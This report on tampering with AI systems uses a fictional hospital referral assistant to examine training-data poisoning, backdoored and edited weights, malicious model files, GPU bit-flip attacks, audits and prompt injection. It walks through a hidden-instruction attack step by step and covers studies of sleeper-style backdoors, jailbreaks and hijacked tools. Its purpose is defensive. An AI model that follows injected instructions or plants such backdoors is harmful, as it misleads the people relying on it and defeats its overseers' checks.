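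In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 work, now includes protection against malicious modification and sabotage in the goal. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center design to protect the secrecy and integrity of running models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has five levels, but they are for protecting research knowledge from disclosure. There still seems to be no graded scale for tampering that would tell an ordinary business what protection it needs against threats such as a dishonest supplier or a disgruntled employee.

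### The dispute over likelihood

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines tampering as interfering with an AI system's development to change how it behaves in use. This is narrower than unauthorised manipulation because it excludes attacks on a finished system, such as a hidden instruction in a letter it reads. The report concludes that nobody has established whether tampering during development is feasible in practice. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some expect these objectives to become more sophisticated and harder to detect as models improve, and worry that a small group could secretly influence very capable systems. Others think security measures will be enough.

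The two sides may be looking at different parts of the problem. An attacker has to get a change past a company's defences and have it do something precise without anyone noticing. Pliny got text into a commercial model's training from outside, but the effect was crude. Lamerton and Roger hid a precise loyalty, but in models they controlled. Neither case shows that someone could do both to a well-defended company's model.

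The lack of known cases is weak evidence that tampering hasn't happened. Banerjee knows of few successful sabotage operations of any kind, and notes that the best ones may be those that nobody hears about. But the possibility of secret attacks isn't evidence that they are common. Ordinary security is probably a good defence against outsiders who have no access, but it is a weaker one against insiders, particularly those who can switch the security off.

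### A threat model for the hospital assistant

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50 percent of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7 percent, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A clinic that hid an instruction in fifty letters to a hospital would then have a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and the hospital's model may be easier or harder to fool, but it shows why a low success rate per letter isn't very reassuring.

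Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, recommend safeguards in proportion to a system's most relevant risks. For the invented hospital, a reasonable ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Threat | Access | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone with a stolen or misused login changes the prompt or the criteria | Credential | Medium | High: it affects every letter |
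| 2 | A clinic hides instructions in its letters to move its own patients up | Text | High | Medium: some other patients wait longer |
| 3 | Criminals lock the system and demand a ransom | Credential | Medium | Medium: staff must read the letters themselves |
| 4 | A state or an insider plants a backdoor in the developer's model | Training data or weights | Low | High: the hospital probably couldn't detect it |
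| 5 | A clinic's old letters skew the provider's tuning | Training data | Low | Medium: the ranking favours some patients |

The second and third threats could easily change places. The clinic's tampering ranks higher because it could go unnoticed for months, while everyone would notice a locked screen within minutes. If the hospital had no staff to read letters by hand, the ransom attack would probably rank first.

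The ranking also depends on what the assistant can do. If it could reject referrals as well as order them, a hidden instruction could deny a patient an appointment, and the clinic would rank first. A defence ministry using the same model would probably start with the backdoor, because it has enemies who would pay for one. The hospital can't do much about a backdoor except ask the developer and the provider how they guard against it.

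## Changing behaviour by changing the model

The hospital probably couldn't detect a backdoor in the developer's model. A precise definition of a model's behaviour helps explain why.

### What counts as altered behaviour

For every input, a language model gives each possible output a probability, and the software around it uses these probabilities to pick an output. For a letter about chest pain, the assistant's model might give "urgent" a probability of 0.90, "soon" 0.08 and "routine" 0.02. The model's behaviour is the full set of these probabilities for every input it could receive.

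The original model gives output y on input x with probability p(y | x), and the model now in use gives it with probability q(y | x). The behaviour has changed if q differs from p for at least one input. A backdoor might leave the probabilities unchanged for ten thousand letters but cut the probability of the output "urgent" from 0.90 to 0.05 whenever a letter contains a certain phrase. A hidden instruction in a letter changes the input x but leaves q equal to p.

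Taken literally, the definition also catches changes that nobody would care about, so researchers measure how big a change is. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same input:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the probabilities for the chest-pain letter shift to 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.0006. If they shift to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, it is about 2.5. Testers usually average the divergence over a set of ordinary inputs, and that average can be very small even if the change on one rare input is very large.

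### Identical files and identical behaviour

Providers often check a downloaded model by its checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the provider has the same file as whoever published the checksum, but not that the model behaves the same.

Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding changes the model's output probabilities, so it can also affect whether a backdoor works. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a hidden response in Phi-2, an openly available model, and found that the exact response no longer appeared after rounding the weights to eight bits. If two hospitals downloaded the same doctored file and only one rounded the weights, the backdoor might work in only one of them.

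Two different model files can also behave almost identically. The doctored Phi-2 would fail a checksum, but on eight ordinary prompts its most probable next word matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked, and the average divergence between the two models was 0.000015. When Tanveer fine-tuned an older model, GPT-2, twice on the same text with different random seeds, the two results diverged about 3,770 times as much.

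A checksum does not detect a backdoor that an attacker added before the developer published the model, because the checksum will match the backdoored file.

### Poisoned training data

The 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A poisoned model should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

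The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, a token being a word or part of one, so the two ways of counting give very different figures:

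| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed if the attacker must supply 0.1 percent | About 7,000 | About 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough in the experiment | 250 | 250 |

Size doesn't protect large models from poisoning, because the attack takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. If the share mattered, few attackers could slip in the 155,000 documents needed. A developer who doubles the training text has twice as much to search for the same 250 documents, and the attacker has more places to put them. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison.

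They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. It reports that after 2 percent of those refusals, or 90 examples, were poisoned, the model complied with harmful requests more than 90 percent of the time when the trigger was present and almost never when it wasn't.

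Ninety letters is not many for a busy clinic, so the hospital might want to raise its estimate for the fifth threat on its list, old letters that skew the provider's tuning. However, the researchers controlled both halves of each example, while the clinic wrote only the letters and the hospital's staff chose the ranks. To match the researchers' results, the clinic would probably need help from someone at the provider.

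Making a model produce gibberish is also a modest goal for an attacker. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training one model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted behaviour survives later clean training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned, then put each through three stages of clean training to make an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text. The other was a folder name containing "anthropic", which would appear on Anthropic's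 computers without the attacker's help.

| Model size | Success with the folder name | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The success rate for a single attempt is lower, but it must average at least about 8 percent even for the largest model and the folder name, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93.

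These runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, in a single training run using the rare string, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4 percent of requests. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but a precise action that survives clean training seems to take far more. How many more is unknown, because Hu and colleagues didn't test small numbers of poisoned documents with the folder name, which worked much better than the rare string. Planting half a million documents may also be possible. Souly and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that someone tampering with Wikipedia could poison 0.27 percent of one widely used training set.

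Ordinary testing would not have caught the poisoned agents. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. Without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. Such tests are better at detecting sabotage.

Filtering the training text gives limited protection. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the planted rule in plain prose worked far better than fake transcripts of an agent obeying it, and plain prose has no unusual format for a filter to detect. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes data meant to make a model favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every mention of the target, and the poison still worked on models from several families.

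### The DeepSeek R1 report

Banerjee and Aarne treat the DeepSeek R1 case as a successful backdoor that one outsider planted in a commercial model. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post of 6 February 2025 by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny also wrote the text that supposedly poisoned the model.

The post's evidence is that R1 dropped its safeguards when a prompt told it to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. R1 had no internet connection at the time, so the post concludes that R1 must have learned how to do this in training from Pliny's public repository, which held prompts for getting round the safeguards of more than 25 models.

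That is a reasonable guess, but the post doesn't say that anyone inspected R1's training data. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media, and a request to imitate a famous jailbreaker might work on a model that had never seen the repository. The experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues are much stronger evidence because they compared poisoned models with clean ones. Banerjee and Aarne date the planting to 2025, but Figueroa was already posting about the result on 29 January that year, so R1 must have learned from something published earlier.

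At about the same time, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics, and some observers called that data poisoning as well. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text planted online months before. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but adds that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. The R1 case is a plausible but so far unproven example of this.

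### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker who can write to the weights file doesn't need any training data to change a model's behaviour. Tanveer, at Microsoft, tried this on 18 openly available models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. The method calculates which weights most influence the model's response to a trigger, then changes them in small steps until the model produces a preset phrase.

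Eight of the 18 models produced the exact phrase in the main round. Two more did so after larger edits, and another did with different triggers. Some of the remaining runs were incomplete. Each result comes from one run, so these counts show that the edit is possible in many models but not how often an attacker would succeed.

The most worrying edit was to Phi-2. It took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.8 billion weights, or 0.0002 percent. Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for change on ordinary prompts. Phi-4-mini had an average divergence of 4.7, so a few everyday questions would have exposed the damage. Attempts at harder goals also failed more often. Phi-2 had not produced a properly formatted request to use a tool after 10,000 steps, although Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B did.

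Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, published in the same month, had language models do the editing. They gave each of five models another network's weights and a plain-English instruction describing the backdoor. The editing models couldn't run the network, see any examples of its task or calculate which weights mattered. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a larger one that recognises images, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that sorted news articles into four categories. For the news model, the trigger was the word "flag" at the end of an article, which was meant to make the model label the article as sport.

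| Editor | Digits | Images | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The percentages give the share of triggered inputs that the edited network labelled as the attacker wanted. Astra needed to change only six of the roughly 235,000 numbers in the digit network, and the network's accuracy on normal digits stayed at 94.99 percent.

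Ordinary testing would catch some editors' changes more easily than others'. Astra's edit to the news model lowered accuracy from 94.79 to 94.50 percent, or about 22 extra mistakes in 7,600 articles, which few testers would question. DeepSeek's edit to the image network lowered accuracy from 92 to 69 percent, which any tester would notice.

The targets were small and the tasks simple, and Wang and colleagues didn't keep a full record of their attempts, so the table doesn't show how often a new request would succeed. Still, the gap between Astra and the others on the news model suggests that the newest models are gaining this skill. Similar tampering has already been used on agents. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a Microsoft Research paper also from November, reprogrammed a few dormant neurons, units that have little effect on the network's output, so that an agent took malicious actions when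 it met a trigger.

All of these attackers can already overwrite the weights, with or without permission. Better editing tools make tampering easier for someone with that access, such as a dishonest engineer, but they don't help a clinic that can only send letters.

### Substituted and booby-trapped files

One way to attack the hospital's provider is to put program code in a model file. Some model formats can carry code along with the weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported such a model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Loading it opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal this kind of attack, because the model doesn't need to misbehave for it to work.

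A malware scanner might detect malicious code hidden in a model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats scanning as the first line of defence against such files, and Microsoft scans widely used models in its own catalogue. Storing the weights in a format that holds only numbers removes the danger from the weights file, but many models still come with separate code that the user has to run.

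In the other kind of attack, the file contains no malware, but the weights themselves make the model behave harmfully. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes "BadSeek", an altered open model that its maker trained over a weekend to insert security holes into some of the code it writes. Its maker openly presented it as a demonstration. A criminal would upload a similar model under a name close to a well-known developer's, or replace the file on a site that people already trust. Microsoft considers this the subtler problem because weights are just numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code finds nothing.

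A checksum catches a swapped file only if the provider gets the expected value from somewhere the attacker can't change. If the file and the expected value come from the same web page, an attacker who controls the page can change both. Digital signatures make this harder, but they prove who published a model, not how it behaves.

Tanveer compares these attacks with the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz-utils, a compression tool used on many servers. Preparing that backdoor took about two years, while the Phi-2 edit took under six minutes. The comparison understates the work of attacking a model, because most of those two years were spent getting trusted people to accept the bad code, and an attacker with an edited model would have to do that too. The xz-utils backdoor was eventually noticed because it made logins slightly slow. An edited model might not show even that sign, because a changed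 weight takes no longer to multiply than the original.

### Bit flips in memory

Memory faults can alter a running model while the file on disk stays clean. When a model runs, its weights sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. Many models store each weight there in half precision, which uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the weight is

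(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

In 16-bit floating point, the weight 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Most trained weights are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes them 65,536 times as large. A single number that large can make everything the model adds to it negligible.

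An attacker can cause such flips without permission to access the weights. Memory chips hold bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows, and reading one row rapidly and repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, for example as another customer of a cloud company that shares GPUs between users.

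*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack produced eight bit flips in the part of the memory it targeted, with the card's error correction switched off. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent.

Earlier attacks on the A6000 produced between 16 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reached about 114,000 on the same card and 377,000 on an A5000, mainly by directing more of the attack at the rows next to the target and less at decoys that fool the memory's built-in defence.

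NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but three can go undetected. The GPUThor tests found 387 double flips and two triple flips in the memory sampled from four cards. With error correction on, the A6000 had an error it couldn't repair about once an hour, and each one stopped the card until somebody reset it. The researchers also gained administrator rights with error correction on, which would let an attacker freely rewrite the model's weights. They warned NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company planned a security notice for late August.

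The cards in both studies use GDDR6 memory. The largest data-centre GPUs use a different type, so these results don't show that a model running on them is equally exposed.

Neither testing before installation nor a checksum of the stored file can find a fault that happens later. A drop in accuracy like the one in 2025 would be obvious within a morning, because the assistant would be ranking letters almost at random. Smaller changes are harder to spot, and GPUHammer cites earlier research in which carefully chosen flips planted a backdoor. The provider can run the same few letters through the assistant every hour and compare the probabilities with those from that morning. If they have changed, reloading the weights from a clean copy removes the fault, but it doesn't remove the attacker, who could cause another.

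### Audits for planted behaviour

Ordinary testing mostly measures how well a model does on typical inputs, while an audit for planted behaviour has to find an input that someone chose so that testers wouldn't think of it. Suppose the trigger is the name of one clinic, which appears in 1 of every 500 letters. A test on 1,000 letters has a 1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, chance of including at least one that names the clinic. But the auditors would see one or two wrong ranks among the assistant's ordinary mistakes, and probably wouldn't connect them with the clinic. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in real letters, the chance is practically zero however many real letters they test.

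A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than particular words. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes one such attack, MetaBackdoor, by researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. A filter that looks for suspicious text would miss this trigger.

Auditors do better if they have a trusted copy of the original model, because they can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for unusually large changes. In the doctored Phi-2, the largest change to a row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average, and Tanveer's threshold for flagging a model was 3. But the method also flagged a model that Tanveer had fine-tuned for harmless purposes. That model's highest score was 14.1, close to the 14.6 of a model backdoored with poisoned data. Comparing weights shows that somebody changed the model,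 which the provider may already know, but not whether the change was malicious.

Without a clean copy, the results are weaker. Tanveer's scanner tries rare tokens as possible triggers and looks for dangerous requests in what comes out. It gave 22 models one of three verdicts:

| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 models without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

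The scanner never labelled a clean model "backdoored", so a provider could act on that verdict. But it never cleared a model either, and labelled every clean model and one backdoored one "suspicious". These results may also overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer adjusted its rules on the same models.

The way an attacker changes a model affects which audit works. A model trained on poisoned data may have memorised some of it, and another of Tanveer's tests made one such model output its planted phrase in 31 of 39 attempts, though never the trigger. The same test found nothing in a model whose weights had been edited directly. Auditors who can only ask the model questions have the hardest task, as Lamerton and Roger found with secretly loyal models. There are also backdoors that provably no practical test can detect.

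The hospital can still look for the changes it fears most. It could take a hundred real letters, replace the name of the referring clinic with another, and check whether the patient's rank changes. It could do the same with the length of the letter, the patient's age or the time of day. These paired tests compare the model's own outputs, so the hospital can run them without the original weights or anyone's permission. They would clearly show if a clinic's name moved patients up the queue, but they would not find a trigger that the hospital had no reason to try.

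## Changing behaviour through what the model reads

With prompt injection, a clinic can change the assistant's behaviour by changing only its input. The model's weights stay the same, so neither a checksum nor a scan for backdoors will find anything wrong.

MIC distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, someone types the malicious text into the model. They might tell it to ignore its earlier instructions, pose as a security researcher who needs malware, or trick it into printing its system prompt by asking it to analyse the prompt's grammar. In an indirect attack, the malicious text is in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. MIC gives the example of a web page with a hidden sentence telling any fact-checking AI to conclude that the page is true. Someone who uses a language model to check the page is then told that false information is true.

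Direct attacks are easy to try. Japan's National Institute of Informatics published an online game, Ailbreak, to collect attacks on language models, and 8,911 of the roughly 58,000 entries succeeded. The hospital is more exposed to indirect attacks, since outsiders send it letters but never type into the assistant.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-written ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A booking program can send its database a command with a gap where the patient's name belongs, and send the name separately. If someone registers under a name that looks like an order to delete all records, the database stores it as a name instead of carrying it out.

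A language model has no separate channel for data. The software around it joins the system prompt, the referral criteria and the letter into one text, splits that text into tokens and gives the model the whole sequence. If s is the system prompt, c the criteria and l the letter, the model computes

p(y | s + c + l)

where the plus signs mean that one text follows another. Any token in the sequence can affect the probability of any rank. The provider can't simply shut off the letter's influence, because the letter is supposed to affect the rank. It should do so by informing the model about the patient and not by giving the model orders, but the calculation doesn't separate the two.

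Developers add markers to show where the provider's instructions end and other text begins. These markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate, and they work only because the developer trained the model to respect them. Training makes a model likely to follow the right instructions but can't guarantee it.

### From a hidden sentence to a wrong rank

Suppose a clinic sends a hospital a referral letter for a patient whose knee has ached for two years, with no warning signs. The referral is routine under the hospital's criteria, but the clinic has added a line in tiny white type at the foot of the letter, telling any software that sorts it to rank it as urgent.

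1. The hospital receives the letter as a PDF. The foot of the page looks blank on screen and on paper.
2. The assistant's software extracts the text and discards its size and colour, so the hidden line now looks like all the others.
3. The input filter searches for known attack phrases. The clinic has avoided them, so the letter passes.
4. The orchestrator joins the system prompt, the criteria for knee pain and the letter.
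5. Without the hidden line, the model would have given "urgent" a probability of 0.03, "soon" 0.12 and "routine" 0.85. With it, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.
6. The output filter checks that the answer is one of the three permitted ranks, which it is.
7. The assistant puts the patient among the urgent cases, and everyone the patient has overtaken drops one place.

A change of one place hardly matters, but a clinic that does this in 20 letters a day could push someone else's appointment into the next day. A clinician who opens the letter may notice and correct the wrong rank, but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake because nothing on the page explains it.

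The damage could be worse if the provider saves money by giving the model several letters at once. A hidden line in one letter could then lower the ranks of the others. Processing each letter separately costs more, but a hidden line can then change only the rank of its own letter.

### Planted documents and altered memory

Someone who can edit the reference documents can affect many letters at once. MIC counts this as a form of data poisoning, although the model only looks the documents up and doesn't learn from them. Many systems search for passages that resemble the current question and add the best matches to the model's input. A false passage about chest pain would therefore affect only letters about chest pain, much like a backdoor triggered by a medical topic. The passage is much easier to remove than a backdoor, since it only has to be deleted. MIC advises providers to limit who can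 write to the document store and to check it regularly for malicious material.

MIC also suggests labelling each outside source by how much the model should trust it, so that an official announcement gets a high rating and an anonymous forum post gets a low one. This helps with text from the open web, but it could backfire if someone plants a false document in a trusted source, because that document would get a high rating.

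Some assistants also keep notes between sessions. If the provider gave the hospital's assistant such a memory, a hidden line in a letter might get it to save a note that one clinic's letters have already passed a clinical review. The hospital could delete the letter that day, and the note would still push the clinic up the rankings months later. Staff investigating the rankings would find nothing wrong with the new letters. They would need to read the assistant's memory and know which letter had led to each note to find the cause.

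### Hijacked tools

When a model can use tools, an injected instruction can do more than change an answer. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant that an attacker could extract data through indirect injection without the user doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a similar weakness in Vincent, a legal research assistant. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, it reproduced the text, and a fake login screen appeared over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. Vincent had done more or less what the user asked, so training it to be suspicious of instructions might not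 have helped. The page that displayed its answer shouldn't have treated it as working code. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

MIC recommends checking each tool call before it runs and restricting the values the model can fill in. The hospital's provider could let the model choose only a rank for the letter it is reading, with no way to name another patient. An injected line could still produce a wrong rank, but it couldn't move anyone else's letter directly.

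### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, partly by using an AI tool inside the company. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies involvement.

Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the names of the engineer's colleagues. In September, a fake recruiter got a second engineer to run malicious code on a company computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to compromise two engineers who worked on the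 wallets, including the one from June. Nine days later, they used one engineer's credentials to launch the theft from the other's computer.

Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. The day after the theft, before Binance had published its account, a security specialist quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI had been involved. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes too far the other way by blaming engineers for letting AI write their code. The June victim did want an AI coding tool, but the harm came from the doctored installer, and the same trick would have worked with any popular program.

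In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the new element. Segal says the fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions didn't require a language model. In ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security is more struck that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction, and stresses keeping assets separate.

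Segal and Salsi can both be right. The AI tool helps explain how the attackers got from one engineer's computer to the wallet team, and the weak separation explains why that access was worth $6.3 billion. Nobody can say whether the attackers would have found another way to reach the team in the nine days that followed. Binance evidently thought the tool mattered, because it rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls afterwards, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

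The published accounts don't explain how the attackers got the tool to help them. ITPro mentions a "flaw", which could mean that they injected instructions, or that the tool obeyed anyone using an employee's computer, in which case they wouldn't have needed to manipulate the model. The theft is therefore good evidence that an AI tool can help an intruder move from one part of a company to another, but weak evidence about prompt injection.

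### How often injection succeeds

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that injection success rates varied widely by setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

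Repeated attempts clearly help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The right-hand column shows the results calculated on that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the actual results, which come from the security firm Gray Swan and are for an older model.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
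|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some attacks keep failing however often the attacker tries. The rough estimate for the hospital, a 97 percent chance of success over fifty letters, is therefore probably too high. With Opus 4.5's figures, the estimate would be between 34 and 63 percent. A clinic also learns much less from each attempt than a tester does, because it sees only the appointment date, weeks later.

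Newer models do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan test. According to Cross, OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, published in October, were 99.99 percent robustness against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection. Indirect injections therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones, 2.87 percent of the time compared with 0.01 percent.

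Good scores on one test may not carry over to another. PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach* around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and says the benchmark has the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider. It also says that no other known benchmark's attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from alarming results, but a harder test is still useful.

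FrontierBreach tests for serious harm, such as stolen data, ransomware and unauthorised control of systems. Moving a knee patient up a queue is much less serious, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous actions might still do it. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its own rate of successful attacks matches the published ones. It could add test instructions to a few hundred old letters and count how many patients' ranks change.

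### Priority, filters and labels

Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions over others. MIC describes training the model to follow the system prompt whenever it conflicts with the user's input or outside documents. The results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that this works very well when the attacker is the user and somewhat less well when the attack is in a document.

A priority rule also works only when instructions conflict. The system prompt tells the hospital's assistant to apply the referral criteria, so a hidden line telling it to ignore them creates a clear conflict. But an attacker could instead write that the hospital revised its criteria last week and now treats long-standing knee pain as urgent. The model could accept this as true and still follow the system prompt, so no priority rule would stop the attack.

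Brazil's labour courts have a filter in their AI system, Galileu. In May 2026, according to Mondaq, the filter found an instruction that two lawyers had hidden in a filing and blocked it before the model processed it. The court fined the lawyers about $16,000.

A filter that searches for a list of phrases is fast but misses any phrase not on the list. MIC notes that a second language model can act as the filter but makes mistakes and may slow the system down. The second model also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to fool it too. MIC recommends using both kinds of filter.

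Even a good filter produces false alarms. Suppose the hospital gets 1,000 letters a day and two contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest letters will flag about 22 letters, about 20 of them honest. Staff can read that many, and they should, because MIC's other options, deleting the suspicious part or refusing to process the letter, could harm a sick patient whose clinic did something wrong or whose letter merely contained an odd template.

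The provider can detect hidden text, whatever its wording, by comparing the text in the file with what a scanner reads from an image of the page and investigating any differences. This won't catch a visible instruction. Filtering the assistant's output doesn't help much either, since "urgent" is a normal answer.

The provider can also label outside text. In MIC's example, one tag marks the user's request and another marks outside data, and the system prompt tells the model to use the data only as reference. Because the tags are also text, a letter could include a copy of the tag that ends the outside data, followed by a line that appears to come from the hospital. The provider therefore has to remove any such tags from letters before the model reads them. MIC recommends using the format the developer used in training, but gives no figures for how much labelling helps.

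Using all of these defences is better than relying on one. If a model resists 97 percent of injections and a filter catches 90 percent, only 0.3 percent would get past both, assuming their failures are unrelated. The real figure is probably higher, because a line written to look like an ordinary clinical note may get past both. Since some injections would still succeed, a system that had to be immune would need a different design.

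### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Every referral letter is meant to influence the hospital. A family doctor who writes "please see her soon" is trying to move a patient up the queue, and the hospital invites this by asking for letters. So the hospital can't define manipulation as any attempt to affect the order of the queue.

A Connecticut court considered a similar problem in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided on 6 August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type telling any AI that reviewed it to agree with him. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings* reports that Judge Walter Spader revoked his right to file electronically, although Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings and the instructions had no effect. Spader held that the attempt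 was wrong in itself. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, think this is probably the first US decision to punish an injection attack aimed at a court.

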